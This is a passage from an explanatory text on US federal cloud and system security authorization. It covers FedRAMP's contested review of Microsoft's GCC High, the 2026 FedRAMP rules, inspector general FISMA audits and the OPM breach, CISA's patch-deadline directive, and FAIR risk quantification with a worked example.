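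In the summer of 2023, Chinese state-sponsored hackers stole emails from senior officials through GCC, a cheaper Microsoft government cloud that FedRAMP had already authorized. After a call with the White House, FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, believed he had its support to hold every provider to the same standard. That October he ended the review of GCC High and told Microsoft it would have to start again if it still wanted an authorization. His staff had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 detailed technical sessions. A reviewer told Justice Department officials that "we can't even quantify the unknowns", and that the team had found a problem every time it managed to see inside part of the system.

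Microsoft and the Justice Department objected. At a meeting in December 2023, Bergin argued that FedRAMP should essentially accept the findings that the department and the assessor had already made. Rogers, by then the department's chief information officer, supported him. Bergin's argument has some force, because FedRAMP decides which assessors are qualified and could discipline or replace those whose work it distrusts. But if the former reviewer's account is accurate, FedRAMP had reason to think the official assessment did not reflect what the assessors knew.

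Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025. The company said the hiring had no connection to her earlier decisions on GCC High, and that she stood by the department's rigorous evaluation.

Meanwhile more agencies had adopted the product, taking the Justice Department's authorization as a sign that it met federal standards. Defense contractors such as Boeing had bought it too. The Pentagon required contractors' cloud services to meet FedRAMP standards, and some feared they were out of compliance because the product lacked a FedRAMP authorization.

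A new director, Pete Waterman, restarted the review in 2024 with a new team, which set aside the argument over diagrams and looked at other evidence. The team finished reviewing only two of the many services, Exchange Online and Teams. It found fundamental problems with how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how promptly it repaired them, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". Microsoft said FedRAMP never gave it this feedback. Bergin called the findings "pretty damning" when ProPublica read them to him.

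FedRAMP authorized GCC High on 26 December 2024, with conditions for continued oversight. In its summary, it noted that refusing authorization would affect agencies already using the product. In an attached cover report, it listed deficiencies, warned of unknown risks, and urged agencies to review the package carefully and take their questions to Microsoft. Microsoft says it has since met the conditions.

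### Why refusal became so difficult

In early 2020 the Justice Department could have rejected GCC High by choosing another product or keeping its old data centers longer. Once its staff had moved their email and files, rejecting it would have meant moving all that data again. By 2024 several agencies and many contractors were in the same position. FedRAMP's reviewers had by then learned more about the product, much of it unfavorable, but they would have needed much stronger evidence to justify a refusal than in 2020.

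Wide use does not by itself make approval the better choice, since every additional agency also puts more data at risk. But FedRAMP could see the harm of refusing more clearly than the harm of approving. It knew which agencies a refusal would disrupt, and their officials could call to complain. It had no estimate of the loss a refusal might prevent, and the people whose records were in the system did not know that FedRAMP was deciding whether to approve it.

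There is a reasonable case for FedRAMP's decision. The Justice Department considered the cloud an improvement on its old data centers, so a hurried move off it might have made the department's records less safe. Refusing authorization would not have cancelled the ATOs agencies had already signed, while authorizing with conditions at least gave FedRAMP a formal basis for supervising Microsoft. But the conditions are effective only if FedRAMP is willing to revoke the authorization when Microsoft breaks them, and revocation becomes more disruptive as more agencies adopt the cloud.

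FedRAMP had no fixed deadline, unlike the officials who launched HealthCare.gov, but agencies could adopt the product during FedRAMP's long review, which made refusal harder. Limiting new users during the review, or having a tested plan for moving agencies to another service, would have kept refusal practical. A faster review would have helped too, but only if missing evidence led to a refusal.

### An unassessed risk is not an acceptable one

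An official who judges a risk acceptable has estimated it, at least roughly, and decided that the benefits are worth it. Rogers made a judgment of this kind in 2020, although ProPublica's sources dispute how good the evidence was. FedRAMP's reviewers never did, because they could not tell how well Microsoft protected data in transit. They did not find that it protected the data badly. With the diagrams missing, the encryption could have been sound throughout or had gaps that nobody had found. The reviewers had grounds for suspicion because they had discovered a problem whenever they could see inside.

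An agency may sometimes have to run a system whose risk nobody can assess, for instance because the old one is failing. The authorizing official should record that the risk is unknown, keep the most sensitive data out of the system, and set a date by which the provider must supply the evidence. FedRAMP's cover report did some of this. But from then on, the statutory presumption of adequacy applied to the package despite the report's warning of unknown risks, and an official who looked only at the Marketplace would have seen no difference between this authorization and any other.

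In 2025, Justice Department officials learned from ProPublica's reporting that Microsoft had been using engineers in China to help maintain its government cloud systems, including GCC High, despite the department's restriction on non-citizens. Microsoft acknowledged that its written security plan did not mention foreign engineers but said it had told department officials about them before 2020. It has since ended the practice. ProPublica does not report that the engineers misused their access or that anyone has broken into GCC High.

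Accounts differ on who was supposed to resolve such doubts. In a July 2024 memorandum, the White House said it expected FedRAMP to rigorously review providers' security claims. GSA now says that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to make sure agencies have enough information to decide. Microsoft likewise says that final risk acceptance rests with the agencies' authorizing officials. This is correct under federal policy, but it is less reassuring in practice because many agencies lack the staff for a thorough review and so rely on FedRAMP.

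### The Consolidated Rules of 2026

*Propelling Change* (2026) announced new rules that FedRAMP released on 25 June 2026. They cover both the older certification system, Rev5, and its replacement, FedRAMP 20x, under which providers submit measurable evidence of security instead of long written plans. FedRAMP now calls its decision a "certification" so that nobody confuses it with an agency's ATO.

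Four classes replace the old impact levels. Classes B, C and D correspond to low, moderate and high, according to *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Class A is a transitional class for providers that intend to move up. FedRAMP (2026) admits providers to Class A based on a recent assessment under another framework, such as the commercial standard SOC 2, and a further check by a FedRAMP-recognized assessor is optional. Class D is not yet generally available under 20x. FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services* reported that a pilot would begin in the first or second quarter of fiscal 2027, so a product like GCC High would still need the older system for now.

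Providers must supply much of their evidence as structured data that software can read, and an application must describe the service as the provider verified it within the previous seven days. A record of security decisions and an overview of the package replace the system security plan. FedRAMP has also replaced the plan of action and milestones (POA&M) for cloud services with a list of accepted weaknesses, because it found that providers mostly used POA&Ms to leave weaknesses unfixed for long periods. The new list is more candid, but an agency no longer has a promised repair date to hold the provider to. The provider compiles the list and has accepted the weaknesses on it, but the agency's authorizing official must still decide whether the agency accepts them too.

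Providers can make most changes without asking permission. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts them into three types:

| Type of change | Example | Notice to FedRAMP and agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary software patches | None |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services | Within 10 business days after finishing |
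| Transformative | Training an AI system on federal customers' data | 30 and 10 business days before starting, then within 5 days of finishing and 5 days of verifying |

FedRAMP can require advance approval of a change only under a corrective action plan or another agreement, and in an emergency a provider may make the change first and send the notices later. This lets providers repair and improve their services quickly. But an agency that objects to a transformative change has about six weeks to persuade the provider, restrict its own use or leave, and few agencies could move their email that quickly.

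Every quarter, providers must also report their accepted vulnerabilities, major changes and security incidents. The main deadlines, most of them from FedRAMP's *Important Deadlines*, run for two and a half years:

- **4 July 2026:** The rules take effect, and new 20x applicants must follow them.
- **7 December 2026:** Providers must have adopted the rules on finding and reporting vulnerabilities, according to a legal summary on Mondaq.
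- **1 January 2027:** The rules become mandatory for existing services and new Rev5 applicants, though some grace periods continue.
- **11 June 2027:** FedRAMP stops accepting new Rev5 applications.
- **1 February 2028:** The last grace periods end, and services that do not fully comply lose their certification.
- **31 December 2028:** The 2026 rules expire by this date. Existing Rev5 certifications stay active at least until then.

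### Would the new rules have stopped GCC High?

The rules deal most directly with the missing diagrams. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires providers to identify, document and explain the information flows for everything in the service, so a provider could no longer treat a request for this information as unusual. The rule does not specify how detailed the explanation must be, so Microsoft and FedRAMP could argue again over whether a particular document was good enough.

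FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) also gives assessors clearer duties. They must inspect the security measures themselves, including the code where appropriate, rather than rely on documents or screenshots. Under FedRAMP's guidance, they should report where evidence failed, was lacking or remained in dispute. An assessor who could not get information from Microsoft would therefore have to report that where agencies could read it. The provider adds the assessor's summaries to the package, but the assessor must check that the provider has not altered them inappropriately.

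The provider still chooses and pays the assessor. FedRAMP's (2026) recognition rules for assessors forbid them from letting provider demands influence an assessment and from assessing a service within two years of advising on it. FedRAMP can revoke a firm's recognition, and a second revocation is permanent. These penalties give an assessor a reason to be honest even when honesty might lose it a client, but they work only if FedRAMP discovers the problem. FedRAMP can avoid this conflict of interest by assessing a service itself, but it describes such assessments as "extremely rare." It could not easily do many more, since ProPublica reported that it had roughly two dozen employees left and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade.

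The rules do less to prevent agencies from deploying a service while it is under review. A provider can now seek certification from the program without an agency sponsor, so FedRAMP can finish its review before any agency depends on the service. But an agency may still authorize a service first while the agency path remains open. The Marketplace also lists services at an early stage of implementation, before they have applied, which could advertise them in the same way that the "in process" listing advertised GCC High.

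FedRAMP has promised to be stricter about revocation. It says it will grant no extensions beyond the grace periods, whatever progress a provider has made, and will withdraw certification with public notice. A fixed rule could help an official resist pressure from a large provider and its customers, because the official could not grant an exception. FedRAMP has not yet had to apply the final February 2028 deadline to a service that many agencies use every day.

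## How are authorization decisions audited?

After an authorizing official signs, others can examine the decision. Each agency has an inspector general, who audits and investigates it independently of its management. The inspector general can recommend that the agency switch off a system but cannot order it to. FISMA requires the inspector general, or an outside auditor, to evaluate the agency's security program every year, and OMB sends Congress an annual summary of the results. GAO compares agencies and sometimes audits a single system, as it did with HealthCare.gov. Congressional committees hold hearings, usually after something has gone wrong.

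### How inspectors general score an agency

The annual evaluation grades an agency's security program as a whole, not each authorization. For fiscal 2025, OMB chose 20 core metrics and 5 supplemental ones, as the Treasury Office of Inspector General (2025) explains. Auditors place each metric on a five-level scale, which also appears in the NLRB's *FY 2025 Final FISMA Audit Report*, an audit of the National Labor Relations Board:

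1. *Ad hoc:* staff deal with security case by case, without formal policies.
2. *Defined:* the agency has written policies but does not follow them consistently.
3. *Consistently implemented:* staff follow the policies, but the agency has few measures of whether they work.
4. *Managed and measurable:* the agency measures how effective its policies and procedures are.
5. *Optimized:* the agency uses what it learns to keep improving them.

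OMB regards level 4 as effective. Inspectors general must explain any metric rated below level 4, according to the *FY 2025 IG FISMA Metrics Evaluation Guide* (2025) from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps protect civilian agencies' networks. The overall rating depends on an average, so strong scores can offset weak ones, according to the auditors of CIGIE, the inspectors general's own council. A level 4 rating is evidence that an agency measures its controls, but not that its residual risk is low, because the agency could measure its weaknesses carefully and accept all of them.

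Auditors can't test every control on every system, so they take samples. For the Department of Education's audit, the accounting firm Williams Adley picked five systems by rotation. CIGIE's auditors reviewed selected controls on one system. At the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, the inspector general audits every system on a rotating basis and covered five in fiscal 2014. OPM had 47 major systems, and auditing them all at that pace would take more than nine years. An authorization lasted three years, so many would expire before an auditor looked closely at the system.

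An auditor reports a finding when an agency departs from a rule, a standard or its own plan. Suppose an inspector general examines the fishing permit site nine months after launch and discovers that the agency has not extended log storage, which it had promised to do within five months. The inspector general would report the delay as a finding, but probably not the backup server in the flood zone, because the authorizing official accepted that risk in the proper form.

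Findings also vary in seriousness. *Statement of Michael R. Esser* (2015), testimony to Congress by OPM's assistant inspector general for audits, describes a *material weakness* as a deficiency so severe that it prevents an organization from adequately protecting its data. A *significant deficiency* is less serious.

### What the scores show

Most large civilian agencies have fallen short of OMB's standard. GAO reported that inspectors general rated 18 of 23 such agencies "not effective" in 2021 and 15 in 2022, according to FEDweek's *GAO Calls FISMA Implementation ‘Mostly Ineffective’*. Those counts are several years old. Audits for fiscal 2025 show that agencies differ widely.

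The EPA Office of Inspector General (2026) rated the Environmental Protection Agency at level 4 overall, with 19 of its 25 metrics at that level. The OPM Office of the Inspector General (2025) rated OPM at level 2. The Small Business Administration reached level 5 for incident response, but FedScoop reported that it was below level 4 in the other nine areas. Auditors working for the HHS Office of Inspector General judged the Department of Health and Human Services, the parent of CMS, "Not Effective" for the sixth consecutive year.

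An audit can rate a program effective and still find many problems. Williams Adley (2025) rated the Education Department's program effective, with nine of its ten areas at level 4 or higher, but identified sixteen conditions that needed attention.

Agencies sometimes dispute the grades. In July 2026 the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs reported continuing deficiencies that could leave critical systems open to intruders, according to MeriTalk's *Audit Faults VA FISMA Compliance, But Agency Disagrees*. The department replied that the audit did not fully reflect its current program. The audit covered a fiscal year that had ended ten months earlier, so both sides may have been partly right.

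Agencies and inspectors general told GAO that some of the metrics were not useful. GAO recommended that OMB improve how the metrics address risk, performance goals, staffing and agency size, ExecutiveGov reported. OMB's own ratings have been more favorable. One of its annual reports to Congress rated 72 agencies as "managing risk", up from 62 in fiscal 2018 and 33 the year before, according to PubKGroup's *Government’s Annual Cyber Report Shows Improvements Across the Board*. Those figures cover more agencies and an earlier period than GAO's, so they don't directly contradict GAO's findings, but they show how much an assessment can depend on the measure used.

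### Signature, controls and judgment

An auditor can ask three different things about an authorization, and the answers need not agree. OPM's fiscal 2014 audit illustrates how far auditors usually get with each:

| Question | How an auditor can check | Result at OPM in fiscal 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a valid signature? | Compare the list of systems with the signed, unexpired authorizations | 11 of 47 systems had no valid authorization |
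| Were the described controls in place? | Test the controls | Scans of sample servers found many without timely patches |
| Was accepting the risk a sound judgment? | Examine what the official knew, what harm was likely and what the alternatives were | No direct verdict |

Auditors seldom rule on the official's judgment because they have little to measure it against. OMB requires a signature, and NIST describes the controls in detail, but federal law sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. If an official reviewed a complete package and accepted a large risk, an auditor who objected would be substituting their own judgment for the official's. Hindsight can also mislead auditors, because a breach may follow a reasonable decision and may not follow a reckless one.

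But auditors can still check whether the official had a reasonable basis for deciding. In its *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit FY 2014* (2014), OPM's inspector general found that the agency had not fully documented which weaknesses on its servers and databases it had accepted. The auditors had first recommended such a record in 2011. Without it, nobody could tell whether a manager had accepted a weakness or everyone had missed it. OPM also lacked an agency-wide risk assessment and a risk register, so an official who signed for one system had little information about how its risks might combine with those of other systems.

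### The missing authorizations at OPM

OPM held personnel records on federal employees and the files from background investigations for security clearances. Its inspector general reported poor authorization packages as a material weakness in fiscal 2010. The packages improved, and the auditors dropped the concern in 2012. In 2014, they found that 11 of the 21 systems due for authorization that fiscal year had missed the deadline and were running without a valid authorization.

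The 11 included some of the agency's most sensitive systems. Two were support systems that hosted more than 65 percent of the systems OPM ran itself. Another two belonged to the office in charge of background investigations. The inspector general's own office co-owned another, an audit-tracking system that held no personal information.

According to the auditors, many offices started the work too late, failed to budget for contractors or did not follow the agency's templates. A core cause was that system owners faced no consequences when an authorization lapsed. The inspector general therefore recommended that OPM make valid authorizations part of system owners' performance standards, and that its director *consider* shutting down systems without a valid authorization.

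OPM's chief information officer (CIO) agreed that authorizations should be current but did not think the lapses amounted to a material weakness. The CIO's office said that some systems might need extensions while OPM rebuilt its network. It responded to the shutdown recommendation by saying that staff would keep authorizations current and avoid interrupting the agency's work. The auditors kept the material weakness in their report and cited breaches that OPM had suffered that year.

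Esser later testified that none of the systems was shut down. According to PBS's *Officials say security lapses left system open to hackers*, OPM's director, Katherine Archuleta, declined to shut them down because doing so would interfere with the agency's mission. Her concern was reasonable, since turning off the two support systems would also have stopped most of the systems that OPM ran itself, much as rejecting Microsoft's GCC High would later have disrupted the agencies that already used it. But she could have taken lesser measures, such as temporarily limiting use or penalizing system owners. OPM tacitly accepted the systems' risk by leaving them running without a current authorization decision.

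### What the breach proves about authorization

The intruders were already inside when the audit appeared. The dates below come from the House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016), except the date of the audit, which comes from the audit itself:

- On 7 May 2014, intruders entered OPM's network with credentials belonging to a contractor for background investigations. Later that month OPM expelled another intruder it had been watching but missed this one.
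- In July and August 2014, they copied the background investigation files.
- On 12 November 2014, the inspector general issued the final audit.
- In December 2014, the intruders copied personnel records from an Interior Department data center that held OPM's data.
- Around 26 March 2015, they appear to have taken fingerprint data.
- In June 2015, OPM announced that the breach had exposed the personnel records of 4.2 million people. In July it announced that the theft of background files affected more than 20 million.

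A shutdown in November could not have prevented the theft of the background files, which had happened about three months earlier. Even the draft audit, which OPM received on 18 September, came too late for that. A shutdown might have hindered the later thefts, depending on which systems the intruders needed. The audit groups the 11 systems by owner and does not identify which ones held the data the intruders took. According to FCW's *The OPM breach details you haven't seen* (2015), investigators believed the intruders had moved into the Interior data center in October, before the final audit.

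The lack of a security control explains the breach more directly than the lack of a signed authorization. OMB had told agencies to require smart cards for logging in to all their systems by the start of fiscal 2012. At the end of fiscal 2014, most OPM workstations required a card to reach the network, but none of the agency's 47 major applications required one. Esser told Congress that full use of the cards would force an attacker to steal more than a username and password. This would plausibly have made the intruders' work harder, although he did not trace their route step by step in his testimony.

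The 36 systems whose authorizations had not lapsed did not require smart cards either. Signing new authorizations for the other 11 would not by itself have changed how anyone logged in. A serious reassessment might have led OPM to require the cards or to discover other problems, such as servers that its scanning tools never reached.

The lapses and the weak controls may also have had a common cause. For years OPM had left security to individual offices, where the people responsible often had no background in it and did the work on top of another full-time job. Esser blamed this arrangement for controls that went uninstalled or untested year after year. In a 2016 report, the House committee's majority staff blamed the breach on errors that ranged from senior leadership to outdated technology, according to Krebs on Security (2016). If so, the missing authorizations were a sign that OPM managed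 its systems poorly, even if they did not let the intruders in.

The number of missing authorizations rose after the breach. OPM paused authorization work while it modernized its network. Esser opposed the pause because the modernization was likely to take a long time. The inspector general's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit FY 2015* counted up to 23 major systems without a valid authorization. FedScoop's *OPM still faces information security weaknesses 2 years after breaches* reported that OPM then abandoned the modernization project and left the affected systems in the old environment.

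In fiscal 2016, after auditors had complained for years about missing signatures, OPM began an "authorization sprint" to catch up. It produced signatures faster than it could produce the evidence to support them. The inspector general acknowledged the effort but found that the assessors "did not have access to enough accurate and complete information" to make valid decisions about risk, according to GovConWire's *2 Years After Massive Data Breach, OPM Still Has IT Vulnerabilities* (2017). The auditors also thought that thorough tests of OPM's networks might have revealed vulnerabilities the sprint missed.

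### Do authorized systems suffer fewer breaches?

OPM's inspector general wrote in 2017 that a missing authorization does not necessarily make a system insecure, but does make it much more likely to contain unidentified vulnerabilities. This is a reasonable inference from how assessments work, not a measured difference in the number of break-ins. The OPM case can't be used to measure that difference, because it concerns a single agency whose systems shared networks, managers and missing controls.

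Comparing breaches at well-authorized and neglected systems fairly would be difficult. Agencies give more attention to sensitive systems, which also attract more capable attackers, so well-authorized systems could suffer more attacks than neglected ones. Neglected systems may also have fewer recorded breaches because nobody is monitoring them. OPM's main monitoring tool received data from only about 80 percent of its major systems in fiscal 2014. Researchers would need to compare systems with similar data, exposure and monitoring, and to separate those authorized on good evidence from those that only had a current signature. Without such a comparison, the main evidence for authorization is the flaws that assessments find and the repairs that officials require.

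### Overdue repairs

Officials often accept a weakness on the understanding that it will be repaired by a date in the plan of action and milestones (POA&M). If the repair is late, the agency runs the risk for longer than the official agreed to. In fiscal 2014, 38 of OPM's 47 systems had at least one repair more than 120 days overdue. The auditors had made a recommendation about overdue repairs two years earlier.

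The POA&Ms were incomplete as well as late. They included every known weakness for only 29 of the 47 systems, and for nine systems they omitted the resources needed for repairs. An official who relied on a POA&M could therefore underestimate how many weaknesses remained and how long they would last.

The chief information officer replied that staff had closed most of the overdue items and that many of the rest depended on outside organizations that were not ready to make the changes. By the final audit, OPM had written corrective plans for 25 of the 38 systems and had added the missing resource information. The auditors also checked one completed repair on each of ten systems and found adequate proof for all ten. They chose the ten systems themselves rather than at random, so the result can't be extended to the other 37.

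These figures come from one troubled agency and don't measure how dangerous the overdue weaknesses were. A system counts among the 38 whether it has one late document or a dozen open security holes. FedRAMP has complained that cloud providers used POA&Ms to leave weaknesses unfixed, which suggests that the problem is not limited to OPM.

### Deadlines an official cannot simply waive

One response is to take some decisions out of the official's hands. On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which sets deadlines for installing security patches. Civilian agencies must comply with such directives by law, although they do not cover national security systems. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases the urgency of a repair on four questions:

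- Can the public internet reach the vulnerable equipment?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the equipment or only partial control?

If the equipment is exposed, the flaw is in the catalog, and an attacker could automate the attack and take total control, the agency must fix the flaw within three days and check whether anyone has already broken in. Other combinations allow more time, and an agency may leave some low-risk flaws until the system's next major upgrade, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the deadlines.

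The clinic planned to leave its server unpatched from March until September. If it belonged to a federal agency and its server were open to the internet, the rule would not allow that delay for a flaw that met all four conditions. Putting the server behind a private connection would probably take it out of the three-day group, because the public could no longer reach it. The rule thus gives agencies a reason to add controls that reduce the risk.

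The directive leaves some room for exceptions. Wiley Rein's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) explains that CISA treats patching as the default but tells agencies that have severe difficulty with a particular patch to contact it. A manager who fears that a patch will break an important service must therefore explain the problem to somebody outside the agency. When HealthCare.gov launched, by contrast, the Department of Homeland Security did not need to know who had accepted the risk.

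The Wiley Rein lawyers describe the deadlines as aggressive and close to unrealistic. They note that agencies may lack reliable information about how an attack works, and that the directive does not address flaws that have no patch or that attackers exploit before CISA adds them to its catalog. CISA set tight deadlines because attackers' use of AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and attacks on unpatched systems. But a rushed patch can interrupt a service, so the best deadline depends on how quickly attackers move and how often patches cause problems.

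Fixed deadlines make audits easier because the auditor can check compliance by looking at when the deadline period began and when staff installed the patch, without needing to know what an official considered acceptable. But someone still has to act when an agency misses a deadline. CISA's earlier rules on known exploited flaws did not penalize agencies that missed their deadlines, according to SecurityWeek. At OPM, the lack of consequences was one of the main reasons authorizations lapsed.

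## How does FAIR estimate the loss an organization is accepting?

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) estimates how often a particular loss will happen and how much it will cost. Officials usually record an accepted risk as a verbal rating instead, such as "high risk" in the HealthCare.gov authorization, but a rating can't be compared directly with the cost of a delay.

### Ratings and their limits

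NIST's 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* contains a typical rating method. Suppose a mail-order pharmacy wants to rate the risk that criminals will steal a staff password and copy its customer records. An analyst rates the likelihood that criminals will try as high, and the likelihood that an attempt will do harm as low. One NIST table combines these into a moderate overall likelihood. The analyst then rates the impact as high, and a second table combines moderate likelihood with high impact into a moderate risk.

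The method is quick, and NIST notes that ratings help analysts communicate with decision makers. But NIST also concedes that having only a few levels makes risks hard to rank against one another, and that experts may rate the same risk very differently unless somebody has defined each level clearly.

Combining ratings can also distort them. NIST lets analysts write the levels as scores out of 100, with "high" covering 80 to 95 and "low" covering 5 to 20. If these were percentages, the pharmacy's chance of harm would be between 4 percent (80 percent of 5 percent) and 19 percent (95 percent of 20 percent). That range nearly matches the "low" band, but the NIST table gives "moderate". The FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* proposes a replacement table based on this kind of multiplication.

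NIST responds that its likelihoods are scores based on evidence and judgment, not statistical probabilities. This addresses the charge of bad arithmetic, but the manager still has no figure to compare with the price of a control. The Open Group's *Risk Analysis (O-RA)*, one of the standards that define FAIR, raises the related objection that formulas that multiply such scores are invalid, because a risk scored 5 is probably not five times as severe as a risk scored 1.

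NIST says numerical estimates are the best support for cost-benefit comparisons, but warns that they can take more expert time than they are worth and lose rigor when they contain hidden subjective judgments.

### Where FAIR came from

Jack Jones began developing FAIR in 2001, when he was the new chief information security officer of Nationwide Insurance. In *Preface by Jack Jones*, he recalls asking senior executives for more funding. One of them asked how much risk the company had, and how much less it would have if it spent the millions he wanted. Jones writes that he could have talked all day about threats and flaws, but had only "lame" answers to those two questions. Kutler's *A VaR Standard for Cyber and Operational Risk* reports that Jones later co-founded RiskLens, a cyber risk software company. He therefore also has a commercial interest in the model.

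Two organizations publish versions of FAIR. The Open Group, a technology standards consortium, published two standards in November 2021. *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)* defines the terms, and its companion on risk analysis explains how to use them. The FAIR Institute, which promotes the model, published version 3.0 in January 2025 as *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model*.

The Open Group and the FAIR Institute define risk in the same words, and their models have nearly identical structures. The most confusing difference is in what they call the probability that an attack succeeds. The Open Group calls it *vulnerability*, which most security staff use to mean a flaw in a system, while the FAIR Institute calls it *susceptibility*, the term used here. The Open Group measures every loss in money, but the FAIR Institute allows other units, such as the probability that a mission fails.

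### The factors

A FAIR analysis starts with a single loss scenario that identifies who might act, which asset they would target, and what harm would result. In the pharmacy's scenario, criminals use a stolen staff password to copy the records of 60,000 customers. An attack that stopped the pharmacy from taking orders would need a separate analysis because it would happen at a different rate and cause different losses.

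The analyst then estimates a few factors. These figures are invented for illustration:

| Factor | Meaning | Pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Threat event frequency | How often criminals attempt the theft | 4 times a year |
| Susceptibility | Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% |
| Primary loss | Direct cost of a theft | $400,000 |
| Secondary loss event frequency | Chance that other people's reactions add to the cost | 50% |
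| Secondary loss magnitude | Size of that added cost | $3 million |

For average values, three formulas connect them:

- Loss event frequency = threat event frequency × susceptibility
- Average loss magnitude = primary loss + (secondary loss event frequency × secondary loss magnitude)
- Average annual loss = loss event frequency × average loss magnitude

If nobody has counted attempts, the analyst can break threat event frequency into *contact frequency* (how often criminals come across the log-in page) and *probability of action* (the chance that they then attack it). A criminal is more likely to act if the records look valuable, the attack looks easy and the risk of arrest looks low. Deleting old records or showing that the page is monitored can therefore reduce the number of attempts without making any attempt harder.

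**Susceptibility.** Analysts can estimate this from records by dividing successful attempts by all attempts. Without records, they compare *threat capability*, the attackers' skill and resources, with *resistance strength*, the ability of the controls to hold them off. FAIR measures both as percentiles of the whole population of attackers. Susceptibility is the probability that capability exceeds resistance:

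Susceptibility = Pr(threat capability > resistance strength)

Suppose the criminals interested in pharmacies are spread evenly from the 40th to the 80th percentile, and the log-in page can resist anyone up to the 78th. Only the criminals in the top 2 of those 40 percentile points will get in, so susceptibility is 5 percent. Raising resistance to just above the 79th percentile would reduce it to 2 percent. No analyst can measure a log-in page's resistance that finely. The Open Group observes that a rope has a strength rating in pounds per square inch, but security controls have no scale as well defined. It advises analysts to estimate at the highest level for which they have good data and to break a factor into parts only when that helps.

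**Magnitude.** FAIR sorts losses into six forms, any of which can be primary or secondary. Primary losses come directly from the event. Secondary losses come from the reactions of customers, regulators, investors and others. The pharmacy's estimate might divide like this:

| Form of loss | Primary | Secondary |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity: staff can't do their normal work | $130,000 | – |
| Response: investigators, then notices and credit monitoring for customers | $220,000 | $600,000 |
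| Replacement: new computers | $50,000 | – |
| Fines and judgments | – | $1,400,000 |
| Reputation: customers who leave | – | $1,000,000 |
| Competitive advantage: stolen trade secrets | – | – |
| **Total** | **$400,000** | **$3,000,000** |

Every figure in the table is a loss to the pharmacy. If a customer's employer learns about a psychiatric prescription, the estimate includes the customer's suffering only to the extent that it costs the pharmacy money, for example in a lawsuit.

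The Open Group also counts a theft as a loss event only once the organization has detected it. This definition makes sense for predicting when an organization will have to pay, but it means the Office of Personnel Management had not yet suffered a loss event when intruders copied its background investigation files unnoticed in the summer of 2014.

### The average loss and the value of a control

With these estimates, the pharmacy's average annual loss takes three steps to calculate:

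1. Four attempts a year at a 5 percent success rate give 0.2 loss events a year, or one every five years on average.
2. A primary loss of $400,000 plus a 50 percent chance of another $3 million gives an average of $1.9 million per event.
3. Multiplying 0.2 events by $1.9 million gives an average loss of $380,000 a year.

Requiring staff to log in with physical security keys would cost the pharmacy $150,000 a year. If the keys cut the success rate to 2 percent, the pharmacy would expect 0.08 events a year and an average annual loss of $152,000. The keys would reduce expected losses by $228,000 a year, which is $78,000 more than they cost. With these estimates, the pharmacy can answer both of the questions Jones was asked.

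It also shows where a disagreement would change the decision. Suppose the pharmacy's lawyer thinks that only 20 percent of thefts would lead to secondary losses. The average event would then cost $1 million, and the keys would save $120,000 a year, which is $30,000 less than they cost. The keys save more than they cost only if the chance of secondary loss is above about 28 percent. When analysts can't agree on an estimate, the Open Group suggests running the analysis with each figure to see whether the result changes much. Here the lawyer's figure would reverse the recommendation, so the pharmacy should find out how often similar thefts have led to lawsuits before it spends much time refining the cost of new computers.

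Security keys are one of four kinds of control that the Open Group distinguishes by the factor they change:

- *Avoidance controls* reduce contact. The pharmacy could make the log-in page reachable only from its own network.
- *Deterrent controls* make criminals less willing to act, as visible monitoring might.
- *Vulnerability controls* make an attempt less likely to succeed. Security keys and patches belong here.
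- *Responsive controls* limit the damage, for example through a rehearsed plan for dealing with a theft.

A control can be excellent and still do little for a given scenario, just as the clinic's backup would do little about stolen records.

### What the average conceals

The pharmacy's average loss is $380,000 a year, but in most years it will lose nothing to this kind of theft, and in a few it will lose millions. A manager who sees only the average might set aside $380,000 and be badly short of money after the first theft.

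A *Poisson model* gives the chance of each number of events in a year. It assumes that events happen independently of one another at a steady average rate. If the rate is λ, the chance of no events is e^−λ, so the chance of at least one is:

1 − e^−λ = 1 − e^−0.2 ≈ 0.18

The pharmacy therefore has about an 18 percent chance of at least one theft in the coming year. The chance is slightly less than 20 percent because two or more thefts will occasionally happen in the same year, with a probability of a little under 2 percent in the model.

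The chance of at least one theft also grows with the length of the acceptance. Federal authorizations have often lasted three years, and over that period the pharmacy's chance is about 45 percent. A manager who accepts an 18 percent chance for one year may be unwilling to sign for three.

### Replacing single values with ranges

The Open Group asks analysts to estimate ranges because nobody knows exactly how many attempts criminals will make or how much a lawsuit will cost. The analyst should be 90 percent sure that the range contains the true value, with a 5 percent chance that the value lies below it and a 5 percent chance that it lies above. A range can be accurate but too wide to be useful. The Open Group gives the example of estimating a Boeing 787's wingspan at between 1 and 1,000 feet, which would not help anyone build a hangar.

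People can practice making such estimates, a skill called *calibration*. In one exercise, the analyst imagines choosing between two ways to win $1,000. The first pays if the true value falls inside the analyst's range, and the second is a wheel spin with a 90 percent chance of winning. An analyst who prefers the wheel is less than 90 percent sure of the range and should widen it. ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors and risk managers, points out in *From Measurement to Management* that estimates can also come from large data sets that the analyst has filtered for relevance.

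The pharmacy's analyst settles on these ranges, whose averages are close to the earlier single values:

| Factor | 90% range |
|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 2 to 7 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% to 10% |
| Primary loss | $150,000 to $820,000 |
| Chance of secondary loss | 50% (a single value, for simplicity) |
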